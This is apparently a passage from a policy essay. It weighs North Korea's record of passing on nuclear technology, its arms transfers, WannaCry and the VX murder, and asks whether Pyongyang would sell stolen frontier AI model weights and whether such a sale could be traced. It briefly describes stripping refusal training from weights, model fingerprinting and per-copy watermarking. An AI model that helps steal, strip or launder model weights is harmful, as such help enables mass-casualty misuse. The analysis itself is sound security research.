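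The public briefing did not interrupt the talks. The White House called the help to Syria a "dangerous manifestation" of North Korea's nuclear activities but said it would continue to negotiate, according to Associated Press' *White House* (2008). An American delegation was in North Korea that week, pressing for a full account of its nuclear work, as Christian Science Monitor's *With Syria 'reactor' video, U.S. sends a warning* reports. Officials hoped the disclosure would show Pyongyang there was no point in hiding anything.

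On 11 October 2008 the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The country had been on the list since 1988, after its agents blew up a South Korean airliner, killing 115 people. North Korea had stopped disabling Yongbyon in August because the removal was taking too long, and it resumed the work afterwards. The talks collapsed that December over how to verify its declaration.

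The sequence of events gives some support to the conclusion that North Korea learned it could spread nuclear technology without punishment. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, Bush warned that he would hold it "fully accountable" for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material. North Korean nuclear officials were still near the reactor in 2007, and they came back to help after Israel destroyed it. Bush had the evidence and chose not to act on his warning, although North Korea could argue that a reactor without fuel was not nuclear material.

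The United States was lenient for reasons that may not apply another time. It removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of a deal to stop plutonium production at Yongbyon, which it considered more urgent than punishing the sale of a reactor that Israel had already destroyed. The removal was a concession to a government that had just been caught, but it did not formally excuse the sale, because American law ties the list to support for terrorism, which doesn't include selling a reactor to a government.

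In July 2009 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Namchongang, a North Korean trading company widely reported to have bought parts for the Syrian reactor, and on its director, Yun Ho Jin. But the Council acted after another North Korean nuclear test, and its stated reasons for listing the company did not mention Syria. In 2010 a UN panel accused North Korea of supplying banned nuclear and missile technology to Syria and Iran, according to The New Republic's *North Korea, Nuclear Proliferator… And China Does Nothing*. Most later sanctions were for North Korea's own nuclear and missile tests.

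Syria suffered far more than North Korea did. It lost the reactor and whatever it had paid, and it spent 15 years in breach of its obligations. That should discourage other governments from buying a North Korean reactor, and no second sale is confirmed. A customer for stolen weights would have less to fear, because a few servers are much easier to hide than a reactor. Syria built Al Kibar in a canyon and disguised it, but satellites could still photograph it, and American intelligence identified it as a reactor about six years after construction began.

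The inference also overstates what is known about the thinking of North Korea's leaders. Kim Jong Il approved the project, or at least allowed it, before he could have learned anything from the response. He died in 2011, and his son, Kim Jong Un, may have drawn a different lesson. The record supports only the narrower conclusion that when North Korea was caught passing on nuclear technology, the United States did not treat that as a reason to end negotiations. Kim Jong Un's officials know this. If he held stolen weights, he might reasonably expect Washington's anger to be limited as long as the United States wanted something else from him more.

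### The uranium in Libya

The other suspected nuclear transfer came to light after Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons programmes. Libya had received a large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride in early 2001. This compound becomes a gas when heated, and centrifuges spin the gas to enrich the uranium. The cylinder held roughly 1.7 tonnes, enough to produce about 5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a fifth of the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Libya never enriched it because its centrifuge plant was not yet working.

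Libya's supplier was the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had also sent centrifuges to North Korea. In May 2004 *The New York Times* reported that international inspectors had evidence, partly from interviews with members of the network, that the uranium had come from North Korea. In February 2005 it reported that American government scientists had concluded the same from laboratory tests, with at least 90% confidence.

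The scientists had no North Korean sample to compare with the Libyan uranium, so they worked by elimination. Natural uranium contains a trace of uranium-234, and the amount varies with the ore. The scientists compared the Libyan material with samples from other countries, found no match and concluded that North Korea was the most likely remaining source. But the proportion of uranium-234 can also vary within a single mine, so failing to match a few samples from a country doesn't rule that country out.

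Pakistan was the obvious alternative source, because it makes uranium hexafluoride for its own weapons. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who worked for Khan, had told them that uranium hexafluoride was flown from Pakistan to Libya in about 2001. His account doesn't show where it was made, since Khan could have bought it from North Korea first.

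That possibility led to a political dispute. In March 2005 Dafna Linzer reported in *The Washington Post* that American officials had told Asian allies that North Korea had sold uranium to Libya, but had not explained Pakistan's part. Her sources said that North Korea had supplied the material to Pakistan, which passed it on, and that there was no evidence North Korea knew it was going to Libya. The White House denied misleading its allies. Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and wanted China to put more pressure on Pyongyang, which gave it reasons to play down Pakistan's role and emphasise North Korea's.

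In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which must have had a supply of uranium hexafluoride. North Korea could therefore make or at least obtain the compound by then, but this is only weak evidence that it could in 2001. The uranium sent to Libya seems more likely than not to have come from North Korea. It is much less certain that Pyongyang meant to supply Libya, and the case against North Korea is far weaker here than for the Syrian reactor.

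The middleman is the most worrying part of the Libyan case for stolen weights. Khan's network did business with Iran, Libya and North Korea, and gave Libya drawings of a nuclear warhead. A supplier that sells to such a broker loses control over who buys next, and may never find out. North Korea already uses brokers to launder money and has worked with foreign ransomware groups, so it could sell weights through middlemen too.

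### Governments, and no finished weapon

Neither case is a full precedent for North Korea selling model weights. Syria and Libya had both supported terrorist groups, but they were governments with territory and armies to lose. North Korea is not known to have given either of them a bomb, plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Syria would have needed to run the reactor, build a reprocessing plant and design a warhead, and Libya would have needed thousands of working centrifuges. Both governments were years away from a weapon they could use or pass on, while a buyer could use a model within days.

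A government can still lose control of what it buys. The Islamic State, a jihadist group that wanted mass casualties and used chemical weapons, seized most of Deir ez-Zor province in 2014 and held the area around Al Kibar until 2017. If Israel had not bombed the reactor, the group might have found spent fuel or plutonium there, unless the Syrian army had moved it in time.

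## How reckless is the record? Transfers to armed groups and the deterrence argument

Whether North Korea was reckless depends on the risks it knew about and accepted. When its engineers started work in Syria, nobody in Pyongyang could have known that the Islamic State would one day hold the land around the reactor. For the argument about stolen weights, a supplier is reckless if it accepts a high risk that the recipient will use what it supplies to kill very large numbers of people. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, similarly calls people reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

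Greed, contempt for the law and poor control can all look like recklessness from outside. A greedy supplier may still turn away a buyer who would bring disaster. A government that breaks embargoes and treaties may still choose its customers carefully. A government with poor control of its own tools causes harm that it never agreed to risk. North Korea's thefts and arms sales leave little doubt about its greed and its contempt for the law, but it would take recklessness or very poor control to put a frontier model in the hands of someone planning a pandemic.

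### WannaCry

In May 2017 WannaCry, a ransomware program that scrambled victims' files and demanded payment to restore them, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. The Justice Department described how it worked in its 2018 complaint against Park Jin Hyok, the programmer it also charged over the Bangladesh Bank theft. Earlier versions had spread only inside networks the hackers had already entered. The May version was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It searched each victim's network for vulnerable computers and then tried random addresses on the internet.

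The worm exploited a Windows flaw that, according to eWeek, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found. Microsoft issued a fix in March. In mid-April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published code for exploiting it. On 9 May the security company RiskSense posted its own version so that testers could check their clients' systems. The worm appeared three days later, probably containing some of RiskSense's code.

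WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service, which had to cancel 6,912 appointments in a week. Nobody reported harm to a patient. The hackers earned very little. During the outbreak, SecurityWeek counted about 260 ransom payments worth $78,000 in total, or less than 40 cents for each infected computer. Victims who paid don't seem to have got their files back.

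Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, called the WannaCry attack "indiscriminately reckless", according to Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible' for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017). Thomas (2017) reports that the administration also described it as "careless and reckless". The hackers were reckless if they deliberately released a worm that attacked random addresses, since they accepted that it would reach hospitals, but merely careless if it got out by accident.

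Some experts thought WannaCry was released by accident. Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry* quotes the malware analyst Jake Williams on "mind-blowing mistakes" in the code, including using only three Bitcoin addresses for all victims, which made it hard to tell who had paid. The security company Symantec thought money was the main aim, because the hackers soon released a version that fixed a fault in the payment system. But the hackers could have wanted money and still lost control of an unfinished program.

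The evidence that North Korean hackers wrote WannaCry is strong, since its earliest version shared distinctive code with malware from their other break-ins. Their intentions are much less clear. Whatever they intended, they supplied nothing to anyone, so WannaCry can't show that North Korea would arm a mass killer. But it suggests that the hackers cared little about strangers and could not be trusted to keep a dangerous program contained.

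### The murder of Kim Jong Nam

On 13 February 2017 two women smeared VX, a nerve agent that can kill with a drop on the skin, on Kim Jong Nam's face in a crowded terminal at Kuala Lumpur's airport. He was Kim Jong Un's half-brother, and he died before he reached hospital. The women said they had believed their recruiters' claim that it was a prank show. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia the same day. North Korea denied involvement, but the United States formally concluded in 2018 that North Korea had used a chemical weapon.

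The evidence for North Korean responsibility is strong, and the murder shows contempt for the treaty that bans such weapons. It is weaker evidence that the state is reckless about whom it gives weapons to. The organisers gave two strangers a chemical weapon, but only a tiny amount, just before the attack and for use on one man. The women had no chance to keep any. If anything, the operation shows tight control over a weapon that could have killed many other people in the terminal.

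The murder also shows how limited the consequences of a traced attack can be. Malaysian investigators identified the poison and named North Korean suspects within two weeks. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism that November and imposed further sanctions. Sixteen months after the murder, Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore.

### Weapons for armed groups

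North Korea has also faced accusations of supplying armed groups directly. *Countering DPRK Illicit Activities* (Newcomb, 2011) lists naval craft, weapons, ammunition and engineering services for terrorist groups among the country's offences. Newcomb was a senior economist at the US State Department, so his view deserves attention, but the evidence varies widely between groups.

| Group | What North Korea reportedly provided | Probable route | Evidence |
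|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah (Lebanon) | Training, help with tunnels, rocket parts | Training direct, parts through Iran and Syria | Moderate |
| Hamas (Gaza) | Rocket-propelled grenades | Unknown, probably a state or smugglers | Strong that North Korea made them, weak that it sold them to Hamas |
| Tamil Tigers (Sri Lanka) | Guns and ammunition | Probably brokers and chartered ships | Weak to moderate |
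| Houthis (Yemen) | An offer of arms, including missiles | A Syrian broker | Fairly strong for the contacts, weak for any delivery |

In 2014 a US federal judge, Royce Lamberth, held North Korea and Iran liable for helping Hezbollah fire rockets at Israel in 2006. Experts for the victims said North Korea had given Hezbollah training and advice on underground bunkers, and had sent rocket parts to Iran, which assembled them and shipped them to Hezbollah through Syria. North Korea did not defend the case, so nobody cross-examined the experts.

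Hamas fighters carried North Korean F-7 grenades during their attack on Israel in October 2023. South Korea's intelligence service later released a photograph of Korean lettering on one of the fuses. The lettering shows that North Korea made the weapon, but these grenades have circulated in the Middle East for years. In December 2009 Thailand seized a plane carrying about 35 tonnes of North Korean arms, which Israeli officials said were meant for Hamas and Hezbollah. The flight documents named Iran as the destination. If the Israelis were right, North Korea may have known only that the arms were going to Iran.

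Reports of North Korean arms for the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state until 2009, rest largely on accounts of ships that the Sri Lankan navy intercepted in 2006 and 2007. But North Korean markings on a rifle don't show that Pyongyang arranged the voyage. In the Houthis' case, UN investigators in 2018 described a 2016 letter in which a commander invited North Koreans to Damascus to discuss a transfer of technology. A Syrian arms dealer had offered the Houthis North Korean weapons, including ballistic missiles. The investigators did not establish that any of these weapons arrived.

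North Korea has therefore probably armed or trained at least one such group knowingly, and its weapons have reached others. Most of these weapons seem to have gone through a state or a broker. But everything on the list is conventional, and these groups had territory, supporters or foreign sponsors to protect. None is known to have sought deaths on the scale of a pandemic. There is no public evidence that North Korea has given an armed group a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

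North Korea's dealings with a government make a better case for recklessness. The same UN investigators found that it had sent Syria acid-resistant tiles, valves and other goods suitable for a chemical weapons plant. Some of the tiles arrived in late 2016 and early 2017, after Syria's army had killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013. North Korea must have known what its customer might do, and it went on supplying Syria. The victims were Syrian civilians, who could not retaliate against Pyongyang. This meets the definition of recklessness, although the likely death toll was far below that of a nuclear or biological catastrophe.

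### Why a state might never hand over a bomb

North Korea may have stopped at conventional arms because it lacked a chance to go further, or because it feared the consequences. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that this fear would stop any government from using terrorists to deliver a nuclear weapon. They were responding to the worry that a government might do so, which had helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. Their argument has five premises.

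1. A leader would use terrorists to deliver a bomb only if this allowed him to escape retaliation. Someone who didn't fear retaliation would attack directly.
2. Investigators would identify the terrorists.
3. Once they knew the group, they would identify the state behind it.
4. The victim would punish that state severely, even without perfect proof.
5. Leaders understand this.

The statistics support the second premise. Lieber and Press used a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). Researchers could name the perpetrator in 40% to 45% of all attacks (Leah, *Article Review 25*, 2013). The rate rises with the number of deaths, from 40% for attacks that killed up to four people to 73% for those that killed more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study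 Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). Lieber and Press's *The Sham of All Fears* (2013) reports a rate of 97%, or 36 out of 37, for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally.

With only 37 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%. More importantly, the figures count how often investigators identified the attackers, not how often anyone traced an attack to a state sponsor.

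Lieber and Press rely on a process of elimination for that step. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A leader would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group with a long record of competence and loyalty, and the sponsor of such a group would be well known. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, their short Belfer Center version for policymakers, points out that Pakistan would not trust its future to Hezbollah, and Iran would not trust its survival to Pakistan's militants. At the time, Pakistan was the only state sponsoring terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

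That calculation left out North Korea, which had already tested nuclear weapons, because it was off Washington's list of state sponsors of terrorism from 2008 to 2017. Adding it would lengthen the suspect list by one name, which hardly weakens the argument. A bigger problem is that North Korea may not favour any one group. If it sells to whoever pays, investigators won't have the long, friendly relationship that Lieber and Press expect them to trace.

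A reader of their summary suggested that a state might escape punishment by blaming a small, expendable part of its security forces. Press replied that an adviser who proposed this to Iran's supreme leader would be hanged. A leader who fears a nuclear-armed enemy too much to attack it would probably not bet his life on that enemy's mercy. The sponsor also runs the risk that the terrorists might choose a different target or reveal where the bomb came from, according to The Wilson Quarterly's summary.

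The argument is convincing for a leader who wants an attack. A seller wants money and would be happiest if the buyer never used the weapon. He doesn't need a secret way to attack an enemy, so the first premise doesn't describe him. Fear of retaliation can still stop him, but only if he thinks the buyer is likely to use the weapon, investigators are likely to trace it to him and the victim is likely to punish him.

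### Desperate sellers and smuggling networks

Five years earlier, *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (Levi 2008) had already made an exception of North Korea. Michael Levi, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought that no other nuclear state's leaders had a meaningful reason to give terrorists a weapon. North Korea had reportedly threatened in 2005 to transfer nuclear weapons, and it had sold missiles and helped with the Syrian reactor. Levi acknowledged that selling nuclear material would go much further, but he thought nobody could be confident that there was anything the government would refuse to do for the right price.

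Levi still saw a use for deterrence. He argued that North Korea might sell if it did not fear retaliation, so the United States had to make the threat believable. Perfect proof would be unlikely, and American officials would probably never know whether Kim Jong Il had approved a transfer. Levi therefore wanted the United States to threaten military retaliation if it had strong evidence of a transfer, whether or not the leadership had authorised it. He advised against nuclear strikes or trying to overthrow the government, because North Korea would need a reason to help recover any other bombs it had passed on.

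In *Illicit Activity and Proliferation* (2007), Sheena Chestnut (later Sheena Greitens) found that North Korea had built international networks for smuggling drugs, counterfeit money and other goods, and that some of them involved terrorist groups. The networks earned badly needed foreign currency, but the government's control over them had weakened. She concluded that North Korea had both the means and the motive to export nuclear material, and that a supplier using criminal channels might not be able to control where its goods went. In a 2005 talk that Nautilus Institute published as *The North Korean Criminal State, its Ties to Organized Crime*, a former American official raised a similar concern about organised crime and illicit shipping.

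This weakens Lieber and Press's argument because deterrence works on the person who makes the decision. If an official sells something behind Kim's back, a threat against Kim helps only if it makes him watch his officials more closely. Press accepted that loss of control was a separate danger that the paper had not assessed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation went further and said a nuclear attack was more likely to come from theft by terrorists than from a deliberate gift. Leah similarly objected that the source might be an individual like A. Q. Khan.

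Chestnut's evidence came from trades that need many smugglers, ships and border guards, whereas very few people would be near a nuclear weapon. A frontier model falls somewhere in between. Perhaps only a small team would have access to it, but one member could carry a trillion-parameter model across the border on a pocket-sized disk. *Illicit*, a later study by Greitens, describes how parts of the illegal economy passed into private hands. Kim Jong Un has since tightened the border, and he reportedly decides major arms exports himself. An unauthorised sale of weights is possible, but Chestnut's evidence is too old to show that it is likely.

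North Korea may also be less desperate for money than it was, which would give it less reason to take a terrible risk for a few million dollars. It was emerging from a famine when it agreed to help Syria, but in 2026 it was earning billions from Russia and from theft. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* quotes the South Korean professor Lim Eul-chul, who thinks cryptocurrency theft has become more than a way to cover shortages of foreign currency.

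But North Korea also has less to fear now than when Levi credited it with at most ten nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads, and it has tested missiles that could reach the United States. An American president would have to think much harder before attacking it, even with good evidence.

### Tracing a stolen model

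Deterring a sale of weights depends first on whether anyone could trace an attack to them. After a nuclear explosion, investigators know at once that a state made the material. But a virus designed with a model's help might look no different from one designed without it, so investigators would need the attackers' computers, their records or a confession to learn that a model had been involved.

If investigators found the files, the developer could easily identify the model by comparing them with its own. Separately trained models don't have the same billions of numbers, and removing the refusal training changes most of those numbers only slightly. The developer could also recognise a model running on someone else's computers if it had trained in a secret response. Jiashu Xu and colleagues showed in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) that such a response can survive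 later retraining.

This would reveal whose model it was but not who had stolen it, since several states might have taken copies or an employee could have leaked one. A developer could make tiny, harmless changes to each copy it stores, so that a recovered file would show which copy had leaked and perhaps when. That might link the file to a known break-in, but it would help little if the developer had never noticed the break-in. It isn't public whether frontier developers do this.

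Lieber and Press reasonably argue that Washington worries too much about laboratory methods, because investigators usually solve attacks through intercepted messages, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. A sale of weights would leave many of the same clues. The seller would have to find a buyer, prove that the files were genuine and collect the money, perhaps through brokers whom the police already watch. It may therefore be easier to trace the sale than the model.

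Their 97% is still a poor guide to a biological attack. Most of the attacks in that figure were bombings and shootings, which everyone recognises immediately, and the groups responsible often claim them. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. He had just killed himself. In 2011 a panel of the National Academies concluded that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the weapon were a contagious disease, investigators might not even agree that there had been an attack.

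### Blame, price and ignorance

Suppose investigators proved that a killer had used a model that North Korea stole and sold. The victim's government would be furious, but it would have to decide how responsible North Korea was. The cyber policy expert Jason Healey has proposed a scale of state responsibility, running from attacks that a government tries to prevent to attacks that its own forces carry out. TaoSecurity's *What Does "Responsibility" Mean for Attribution?* (2014) used the scale to argue that the FBI's accusation that North Korea hacked Sony Pictures implied close state direction. Selling weights for some other purpose would rank much lower, especially if the killer was the third or fourth owner.

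WannaCry is a partial precedent. The attack used code that apparently came from the NSA, and reporters asked Bossert about America's share of the responsibility, according to eWeek. Governments still blamed North Korea, which had used the code, and nobody punished the United States. The cases differ because the NSA lost its code, whereas North Korea would have sold the weights, and because the United States is much harder to punish. Even so, a North Korean official could draw the convenient lesson that governments blame whoever carries out an attack and not the source of the tools.

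The price also matters. North Korea would give up one of a limited number of weapons if it sold a nuclear bomb. It could sell a copy of a model and keep using the original. A simple inequality shows how this changes the decision. Ignoring any other costs, a sale makes sense to a seller who cares only about himself if:

$$B > q \times t \times C$$

Here $B$ is the payment, $q$ is the chance that the buyer or a later owner uses the goods for a catastrophe, $t$ is the chance that the victim traces this to the seller and retaliates, and $C$ is what the seller would then lose. Suppose Kim Jong Un values his rule at $100 billion, or about three years of national income. For a bomb, $q$ might be 50% and $t$ 90%, so he would need more than $45 billion, which no terrorist group could pay. For weights, $q$ might be 1% and $t$ 5%, so the minimum price falls to $50 million.

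These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that deterrence could be nearly a thousand times weaker for weights and still stop most sales. A criminal gang is unlikely to pay $50 million for a model that free models will match within months. Whether deterrence works also depends on how dangerous Kim thinks the buyer is. If he put $q$ at one in a thousand, he could accept anything above $5 million.

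He might well put it that low. The purpose of a nuclear bomb is obvious, but most customers for a model would want it for fraud or hacking, and a dangerous buyer could pretend to be one of them. The hackers who handled the sale might know nothing about biology and never test the model's abilities in that field. Lieber and Press assume that leaders understand the risk they are taking. A leader who believed a sale was harmless could not be deterred by its consequences. He would also not be reckless by the definition used here, unless he had avoided finding out whether the sale was dangerous.

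North Korea has a strong reason to pay attention to biological risk, because its hospitals are poor and many of its people are malnourished, so a pandemic worse than COVID-19 could threaten Kim's rule. In January 2020 it closed its borders against COVID-19 sooner than almost any other country, and it kept them largely shut for more than three years despite the great damage to its trade. Since a virus released abroad could spread to North Korea, Kim has a reason to keep an unsafeguarded model away from would-be bioterrorists even if nobody could ever trace the sale. This would restrain him only if someone near him recognised what the model can do, and it would not apply to chemical weapons, since sarin released in Damascus could not spread to Pyongyang.

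### Leaks that Pyongyang doesn't intend

All these calculations assume that North Korea chooses who gets the weights, but a buyer it considered safe, such as a friendly government, could pass them on. If each owner independently had a 10% chance of losing or selling a copy within a year, five owners would create about a 41% chance of at least one leak. The danger lasts only while the model can do something that free models can't, so a leak after a year might add little. But later owners would have less to fear from American anger at North Korea.

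A failed attempt to sell the weights could be worse, because the thieves might then publish them. The Shadow Brokers first tried to auction their stolen hacking tools in August 2016, asking for a million bitcoin, and attracted almost no money. In April 2017 they gave away the tools that made WannaCry possible. North Korean hackers could likewise publish a developer's weights if it refused to pay a ransom, as they published Sony's stolen files after demanding money. Publication would end their own advantage and reveal the theft, but they might still do it to humiliate an American company.

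North Korea might also lose the weights to other hackers. HexagonalRodent left its database open to outsiders. In August 2025 two hackers published files copied from the computer of a man they believed worked for Kimsuky, although some researchers think he was Chinese. A model that stayed on a closed network inside North Korea would be much safer, and a thief would need to remove a very large file unnoticed. Copies on rented servers in China or elsewhere would be easier to reach. The servers' owner could take a copy without breaking in, and the North Koreans, who would have rented the servers under false names, could hardly report the theft.
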